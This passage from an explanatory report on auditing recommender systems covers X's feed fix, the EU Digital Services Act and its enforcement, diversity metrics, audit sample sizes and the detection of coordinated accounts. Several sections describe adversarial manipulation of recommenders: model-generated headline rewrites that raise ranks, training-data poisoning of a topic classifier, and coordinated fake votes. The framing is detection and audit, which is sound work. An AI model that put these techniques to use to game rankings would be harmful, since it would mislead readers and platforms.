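X began testing the fix on a Friday and released it late the following Monday. Bier reported that replies rose by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. He also wrote that users were sending double the average number of posts and replies, which is hard to reconcile with those increases unless it refers to a different group or period. None of these figures directly measures whether the fix worked, because X did not report how often mutual followers appeared before and after the change.

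In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, Zvi found that followed accounts supplied 111 of the first 300 items in the feed after the change (37%), up from 81 (27%) in an earlier count. The increase is consistent with Bier's account, but it comes from a single feed, and the people Zvi follows may simply have posted more that day.

On another occasion, Musk announced that a similar fault, a "significant bug", had led X users to see fewer posts from accounts they followed, and promised a fix by the next day, according to LatestLY's *X 'For You' Algorithm Affected by 'Significant Bug'*. Ordinary errors are therefore a realistic explanation when a feed departs from its purpose, and auditors should consider them before looking for an attacker.

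### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

X published its code voluntarily and could stop. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, imposes duties on the company whether or not it agrees to them.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. The article does not require numerical weights, so a platform could probably comply with a list like Google's six ranking factors, plus an explanation of why some matter more.

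The other duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year whether their services create systemic risks, for example to elections, public health or freedom of expression. They must examine how their recommenders contribute to these risks and whether deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts or automated use, makes the risks worse. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

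Article 37 requires platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and to give auditors access to the relevant data and premises. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a recommender works. It also lets approved researchers obtain internal data to study systemic risks.

| Duty | Stated criteria | Live behaviour | Behaviour under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain main parameters (27) | published by the platform | not tested | not tested |
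| Assess and reduce risks (34 and 35) | not the main subject | assessed by the platform | assessed by the platform |
| Independent audit (37) | auditor can check them | auditor can test it | auditor can test the safeguards |
| Data access (40) | researchers can compare them with the data | researchers can measure it | researchers can study past attacks |

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to holding platforms accountable for adversarial manipulation, because they require platforms to consider people who manipulate the service. But the duty covers only systemic risks to society, so it doesn't cover every departure from a recommender's publicised purpose. For example, a publisher who manipulates the ranking to move a celebrity story up three places doesn't create a systemic risk.

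Researchers approved under Article 40 could help settle the question about mass blocking by requesting daily counts of blocks and of views from recommendations for a sample of accounts. They could then check whether a burst of blocks regularly comes before a loss of views. They would have to show that their project concerns a systemic risk, such as the silencing of candidates before an election.

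In *Excluded to reduce gameability*, the blogger onyxdigital concludes that X did not break the transparency rules of the EU's Digital Services Act by withholding the instructions it gives to Grok, because those rules do not require platforms to publish prompts, model weights or source code. The blogger also finds no general exception for information that people could use to game a system. The closest is in Article 40, which lets a platform ask for a data request to be changed if granting it would create significant security weaknesses. Article 42 also lets platforms remove details that could create such weaknesses from the risk and audit reports they publish. The public may therefore learn that an auditor examined a platform's defences without learning how well they worked.

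The law also leaves out many news recommenders. It defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material for its users. This generally excludes a newspaper that recommends only its own articles, so Article 27 would probably not apply to Le Soir's classifier or MyNews.

### Enforcement against X and TikTok

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it demanded internal documents about the recommender and recent changes to it, ordered X to preserve documents about further changes until the end of the year, and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces. Internal documents can show more than the released code, including why engineers changed a rule and what they expected to happen.

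The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine did not settle whether X's ranking system complied with the law. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation to the risks of X's recommender, including those of switching to a system based on Grok.

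In February 2026, the Commission also reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the law. This finding concerns how the feed affects users when it works as TikTok intended.

Another TikTok case deals directly with manipulation. In December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential election, the Commission opened proceedings on whether TikTok had properly limited the risks its recommender posed to elections, including those from coordinated fake activity and automated use. The Commission has to establish whether TikTok adequately assessed and reduced these risks, but does not have to prove who ran the accounts or whether they changed any votes.

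## How a departure from the stated purpose is measured and explained

Regulators, researchers and newsrooms have very different access to a recommender's data, but they can all investigate it in the same four steps:

1. Turn the public promise into a statement that an observation could contradict.
2. Choose a baseline, meaning what the feed should look like if the operator keeps the promise.
3. Measure how far the feed differs from the baseline, and how much of the difference could be chance.
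4. Test the possible causes against one another.

For three common promises, the first three steps might look like this:

| Promise | Testable statement | Baseline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles are labelled by topic | The classifier agrees with a journalist as often as another journalist does | Labels from two journalists working separately | Share of matching labels |
| Ranking follows relevance, not wording | Two headlines with the same facts get the same score for the same reader | The original headline | Change in score and place |
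| Readers see a diverse selection | The recommended mix is as close to the available mix as a random selection would be | The available articles, and random lists of the same length | Divergence between the two mixes |

*Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the platform honours its agreement with users, and rejects this assumption only if the platform's feed influences users significantly differently from a reference feed. A platform can therefore pass because the auditor collected too little data.

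*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes an audit in which the auditor runs the platform's algorithm and a baseline algorithm on the same inputs, which can be synthetic. The platform fails if the two feeds differ too much for any input, and the auditor sets the maximum false-alarm rate in advance. The paper calls this black-box access, but the auditor must be able to choose the inputs, and an ordinary reader of a news feed has little control over them.

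The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of their paper *RADio*, list the share of each topic at several stages of recommendation on the Microsoft News data. On the test day, sport made up 25.4% of the top five articles chosen by the NRMS recommender. That is less than sport's share of all articles (30.0%), more than its share of candidate articles (16.3%) and close to its share of clicks (24.6%). Depending on the baseline, an auditor could conclude that NRMS recommends too little sport, too much or about the right amount.

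### Testing topic labels

Descampe and colleagues treated the author's label as correct, so a fairer test would have a second journalist label the same articles independently. If the two journalists agreed on 92% of the articles and the classifier agreed with the author on 85%, the classifier would be seven percentage points below the second journalist, rather than fifteen below perfect agreement.

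An operator who keeps old versions of both the classifier and the articles can find out which of them caused a wrong label. This invented example uses an article that belongs under National:

| | Earlier classifier, original text | Earlier classifier, edited text | Current classifier, original text | Current classifier, edited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit caused the error | National | Economy | National | Economy |
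| A change in the classifier caused it | National | National | Economy | Economy |

An adversarial example would produce the first pattern, but an innocent edit could too. To judge which is more likely, the operator can delete one word at a time from ordinary articles and count how many change label after a single deletion. If 3% of ordinary articles do, compared with 40% of one contributor's articles, that contributor's edits deserve a closer look.

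The second pattern could come from new code, ordinary new training articles or data poisoning. Descampe and colleagues point out that poisoning requires control of the training data, which the operator may be able to inspect before use, whereas new articles usually reach the classifier as they come in. The operator can also remove one contributor's articles from the training set, retrain the classifier and check whether the error disappears.

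### Scoring one article in several wordings

A paired wording test compares scores for the same article and the same reader, so differences between articles or readers cannot affect the result. It has four steps:

1. Choose articles at random and prepare several headlines for each. Editors check that every version has the same facts.
2. Keep the model, the reader's click history and the competing articles the same. Change one headline, record the article's score and place, and restore the original.
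3. Repeat this for many articles and readers.
4. Show the original and the new headline to randomly chosen readers in the same position on the page, and compare the clicks.

An invented result for one reader and one article might be:

| Headline | Score | Place among 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.20 | 12 |
| Edited by a journalist | 1.15 | 14 |
| Rewritten by a chatbot | 1.25 | 11 |
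| Rewritten by a model trained on rankings | 1.60 | 4 |

Headlines produced by trained attacks are an essential part of the test. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, plain chatbot rewrites raised an article's rank only about half the time, so a test using those rewrites alone could have missed the recommenders' weakness.

The tester should report the average size of the changes in either direction as well as the average gain. If one article climbs ten places and another drops ten, the average gain is zero, although rewriting moved both articles. An average gain near zero shows only that the rewrites had no overall advantage.

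When the operator defines relevance as the chance of a click, the fourth step shows how much of a gain is justified. For example, if the recommender predicts that a new headline will raise the click rate from 10% to 14%, but the real rate rises only to 10.5%, most of the gain comes from the recommender's error.

Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale, but they changed all 300 target headlines at once and also changed them in readers' histories. A target could therefore move because of its own headline, a competitor's headline or a change in the reader's vector. This is a reasonable way to simulate an attack on many articles, but it does not isolate the effect of one headline.

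The number of comparisons in their experiment can also be misleading. Each run tested 300 targets with 50,000 combinations of reader and history, which produced 15 million comparisons from only 300 articles with one rewrite each. The significance tests compared five training runs on the same targets, so they are good evidence that PACT's advantage persists after retraining, but they do not measure how much the results would vary with a different set of articles.

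### What a diverse selection means

Diversity needs more interpretation than topic labels or wording. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, distinguish four views of what a news recommender should do in a democracy:

- On the liberal view, it helps readers follow their own interests, even if these are mostly celebrity news and cat videos.
- On the participatory view, it gives everyone the same important topics and represents the main political views in proportion.
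- On the deliberative view, it gives different opinions equal space and prefers a calm, rational tone.
- On the critical view, it promotes marginalised voices and makes room for emotional or provocative writing.

The media company chooses which view of diversity to apply. Google promises to expose users to "diverse perspectives" without specifying which view it means, and the same feed could satisfy one view and fail another.

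*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) uses five measures based on these views. Each compares two distributions, such as the topics in a reader's recommendations and those in the reader's history. Scores range from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common.

| Measure | What it compares | Which score is desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics or reading difficulty of the recommendations and of the reader's history | For topics, low on the liberal view and high on the participatory one; for difficulty, low on both |
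| Fragmentation | News events recommended to two different readers | High on the liberal view, low on the participatory and deliberative ones |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the recommended and available articles | Low on the deliberative view, medium on the participatory one, high on the critical one |
| Representation | Political viewpoints in the recommended and available articles | Depends on whether views should appear in proportion, equally or in inverse proportion |
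| Alternative Voices | Shares of minority and majority voices in the recommended and available articles | Medium on the participatory view, high on the critical one |

RADio can also give more weight to articles near the top of the list. An article in position i has a weight of 1/i, so in a list of five, moving the only political story from first to last place reduces the political share of the total weight from 44% to 9%, even though the list contains the same articles.

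### Calculating one divergence

RADio uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is a topic's share of the available articles, Q its share of the recommendations and M the average of the two, the formula is

D = √[ ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ]

where Σ means adding up over all topics. The table applies it to the candidate articles on the test day and the top five chosen by NRMS, using the shares that Vrijenhoek and colleagues list. It leaves out the rank weights and combines the smaller topics.

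| Topic | Available (P) | Recommended (Q) | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3% | 19.8% | 0.0010 |
| Sport | 16.3% | 25.4% | 0.0072 |
| Finance | 6.9% | 1.5% | 0.0136 |
| Food and drink | 6.8% | 9.2% | 0.0013 |
| Lifestyle | 17.1% | 17.4% | 0.0000 |
| Everything else | 29.6% | 26.7% | 0.0005 |

For finance, M is 4.2%, and the contribution is ½ × [0.069 × log₂(0.069/0.042) + 0.015 × log₂(0.015/0.042)] = 0.0136. The contributions add up to about 0.024, and the square root is 0.154.

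Sport's share changed by more percentage points, but finance accounts for more than half of the sum because it lost almost four fifths of its share and the formula is sensitive to relative changes. Readers could not learn this from the score alone, which would still be 0.154 if the two columns were swapped, so an auditor should always publish the shares with the score.

The same calculation for the six days of training data gives only 0.039. On those days, news and finance together made up 40.6% of the candidates and 38.9% of NRMS's top five, compared with 30.2% and 21.3% on the test day. NRMS was trained on the clicks from those six days, which probably helps explain the better match. The mix of news also differed between the two periods. A single day is therefore weak evidence that a recommender neglects serious news.

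### When a divergence is too high

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that RADio scores are not inherently good or bad. Vrijenhoek (2024), in *RADio-*, recommends comparing them with the scores of simple baseline algorithms. For calibration by topic, NRMS averaged 0.572 and random selection 0.662, which means NRMS matched readers' past interests better than chance. This is a good result only if the operator promised to match those interests.

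Short lists diverge from the available articles even without bias. Suppose half of the articles are about politics and half about sport. A list of one randomly chosen article has a divergence of 0.56, whichever topic it comes from. An auditor should therefore compare each list with random lists of the same length, drawn from the same candidate articles at the same time.

Random selection should reflect the available articles on average, but in the 2022 experiment it had the highest divergence on every measure. Its Representation score was 0.258, about twice that of NRMS (0.128). List length does not obviously explain this, because NRMS's lists were short too. Before using random selection as a baseline, an auditor would have to check that it draws from the same articles as the recommender.

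Vrijenhoek and colleagues also suggested in 2022 that the neural recommenders suited a participatory news service because their fragmentation was low. Their scores of 0.88 to 0.90 were low only compared with the 0.94 for random selection, and two readers still received news about mostly different events. The 2024 version replaces this example with one about calibration.

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing a target mix. *D-RDW* (2025) calculates target scores from a chosen mix and the articles and reading histories in its dataset, then ranks recommenders by how close their scores come to those targets. The best score for a given mix need not be 0 or 1. For example, if an operator promised that a third of every list would be politics, its lists should be compared with that third, whatever share of the available articles was political.

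The measures also depend on how a program identifies viewpoints and voices. RADio approximated viewpoints by looking for politicians' names, and counted a named person as a minority voice if it found no Wikipedia page for them. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the second rule largely oversimplified. A feed could raise its count of minority voices with crime reports that name suspects who have no Wikipedia page. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) warns that someone could deliberately design the features that represent content so that a rule has no effect.

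### How a targeted change can go unnoticed

An overall average hides a change that affects few readers. If stories about a strike make up 20% of everyone's recommendations and an attacker raises this to 60% for 2% of readers, the overall share rises by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy can be just as insensitive. LANCE, for example, barely changed AUC.

Complaints are an unreliable measure of departure from the stated purpose because readers see only their own feeds. Someone whose feed omits a story may never learn that it exists, and someone who enjoys the extra stories has no reason to complain. People can also organise complaints against a recommender that is working as promised.

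Total engagement may stay the same if readers click on the promoted stories as often as on those they replaced. It may even rise, which an operator could mistake for an improvement. Vrijenhoek and colleagues observe that the most common performance indicators measure short-term engagement, such as clicks and time on a page, and that operators often choose them because of business demands and the data they have.

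The operator can instead examine particular topics, publishers and groups of readers, but with 100 comparisons at the 5% level, about five will look significant by chance even if nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues used Holm's correction to account for this. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, the next below 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold.

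### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether stories about immigration make up a larger share of recommendations for one group of accounts than for another. The share is 20% in the first group, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25% in the second. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80% power). If every recommendation were independent, each group would need

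n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090

recommendations. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

But recommendations to the same account are not independent. An account that receives one story about immigration is likely to receive more, so 50 recommendations to one account provide less information than one recommendation to each of 50 accounts. The auditor corrects for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

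1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recommendations per account and ρ is the correlation between recommendations to the same account. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Each group then needs about 1,090 × 5.9 ≈ 6,440 recommendations. Rounding up to whole accounts gives 129 accounts and 6,450 recommendations per group.

Collecting more from each account helps much less than adding accounts:

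| Recommendations per account | Design effect | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 208 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 129 |
| 500 | 50.9 | 112 |

Going from 50 to 500 recommendations per account reduces the number of accounts needed per group by only 17. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs about 110 accounts however long the audit runs. The auditor should first estimate ρ in a small trial, because it may be much higher on a feed that adapts quickly.

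Detecting small changes requires a large sample. To find a rise from 20% to 21%, each group would need about 25,600 independent recommendations, before any correction. An audit with a few dozen accounts can find a large skew, but if it finds nothing, there may still be a small or narrowly targeted change.

### What each cause predicts

A significant difference shows that the feed departs from the baseline. Undisclosed design, a fault, biased data or outside manipulation could each produce the same difference, but they leave different traces:

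| Cause | When the change is likely to begin | If the operator reruns the ranking without suspect inputs | What internal records are likely to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed design | With a new version or setting | The change remains | A decision to introduce it |
| Fault | With a new version, or when a data source fails | The change remains | Behaviour that contradicts the specification |
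| Biased data or objective | At retraining, often gradually | The change remains, but different training data or a different objective reduces it | Ordinary training on genuine clicks |
| Outside manipulation | When the altered inputs arrive, or at the next retraining if they are training data | The change shrinks or disappears | Unusual edits, clicks, votes or accounts |

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. If a platform releases a new version every week, a date picked at random has a three in seven (43%) chance of falling within a day of a release. A platform may also introduce a new version to a few users at a time, which makes a sudden design change look gradual. Timing is more convincing if the skew appears only for users with the new version, or disappears when the operator withdraws that version.

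### Detecting accounts that act together

Outside manipulation often requires many accounts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) presents a method that links two accounts strongly if their behaviour is unexpectedly similar. How much similarity is expected depends on how ordinary readers behave.

Suppose two accounts each vote on 20 of 1,000 articles and have eight of them in common. If they chose at random, they would share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 articles on average, and the chance of sharing at least eight would be less than one in a billion. But if both accounts vote only on the 40 articles on the front page, they would share 20 × 20 / 40 = 10 on average, so sharing eight is not unusual.

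Chance matches also become more common as the number of accounts grows. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, so even if the accounts chose articles at random, about three pairs would share eight or more. A group of 50 accounts that all share many obscure articles is much stronger evidence than one matching pair.

Some methods use a threshold to classify accounts as either coordinated or uncoordinated, which *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) calls a crisp distinction. This makes it easy to decide which accounts to remove, but a small change in the threshold can change who counts as an attacker. An auditor can test several thresholds and report whether the main group remains.

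Combining different signals, such as shared links and hashtags, can strengthen the evidence. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One merges all the signals into a single network, and the other keeps a separate layer for each. With separate layers, an investigator can see whether accounts are linked only because they read the same stories, or also because they vote within seconds of each other.

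None of this proves deception, because coordinated behaviour may not involve automated accounts, and members of a campaign may openly agree to vote for an article.

### Replaying the ranking

To measure the effect of suspect inputs, the operator can run the ranking again without them, keeping the code, model and remaining data the same. For example, an article might rank third with all votes counted and 40th with 300 suspect votes removed. Removing any 300 votes might have lowered its rank, so the operator should also run the ranking several times with 300 randomly chosen votes from the same hours removed instead. If the article stays near fifth place in those runs, the suspect votes had an unusually large effect.

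If the suspect inputs were training data, the operator has to retrain the model without them. Two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different recommenders, so the operator needs several models trained with the suspect data and several trained without it. The operator should also try removing the same amount of ordinary data for comparison.

A replay that removes only the fake votes may underestimate their effect, because it keeps votes from real readers who would not have seen the article without the fake ones. Removing all later votes as well would overestimate the effect, because some later voters would have found the article anyway. The two results give a rough range for the effect.

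A departure can have several causes at once. Suppose celebrity stories should make up 10% of a feed but make up 20%, and their share falls to 17% when the operator replays the feed without the suspect accounts. The accounts then explain about three of the ten extra percentage points, and the operator has to look for another cause of the remaining seven.

### Internal records and the limits of outside study

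Replaying the recommender without the suspect inputs cannot distinguish undisclosed design from a fault, because the departure persists in both cases. The two differ in the operator's intent. Design documents, version histories and engineers' messages can show whether someone approved the behaviour or whether it contradicted the specification, as happened when X's recommender was missing data on mutual followers. Logs of each stage can show whether an article was dropped during candidate selection or moved down in the final ranking.

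A company's records can be incomplete, and an insider may be able to alter them, so an investigator should check them against outside evidence, such as saved copies of users' feeds.

| Study design | Timing | Account coordination | Replay | Internal logs | Where it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test accounts | Yes, for changes in the feed | No | No | No | Cannot see whose clicks or votes changed the ranking |
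| Recruited readers who share their feeds | Yes, if they take part for long enough | No | No | No | Sees only the volunteers' feeds and cannot hold their behaviour constant |
| Archive of public posts | Yes, for posts and sometimes deletions | Yes, for public actions | Only for very simple rankings | No | Cannot see clicks, blocks or most recommendations |
| Published code with a research model | Only for published changes | No | Approximate | No | Cannot reproduce the live model or its data |
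| Legal access to platform data | Yes, if the data include dates | Yes, if they include account activity | Only if the platform runs it or supplies the system | Only what the platform has to provide | Depends on the scope of the request and the platform's records |
| Operator, or an auditor with full access | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the operator kept old models and inputs | Yes | Cannot see payments or instructions exchanged outside the platform |

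Outsiders can establish that a feed departs from a clearly stated promise, and sometimes that accounts were acting together at the time. Measuring how much those accounts contributed to the departure usually requires rerunning the recommender without their activity, which only the operator can do. If the skew remains in the rerun, outsiders also need internal records to tell whether it came from an undisclosed decision or a mistake.
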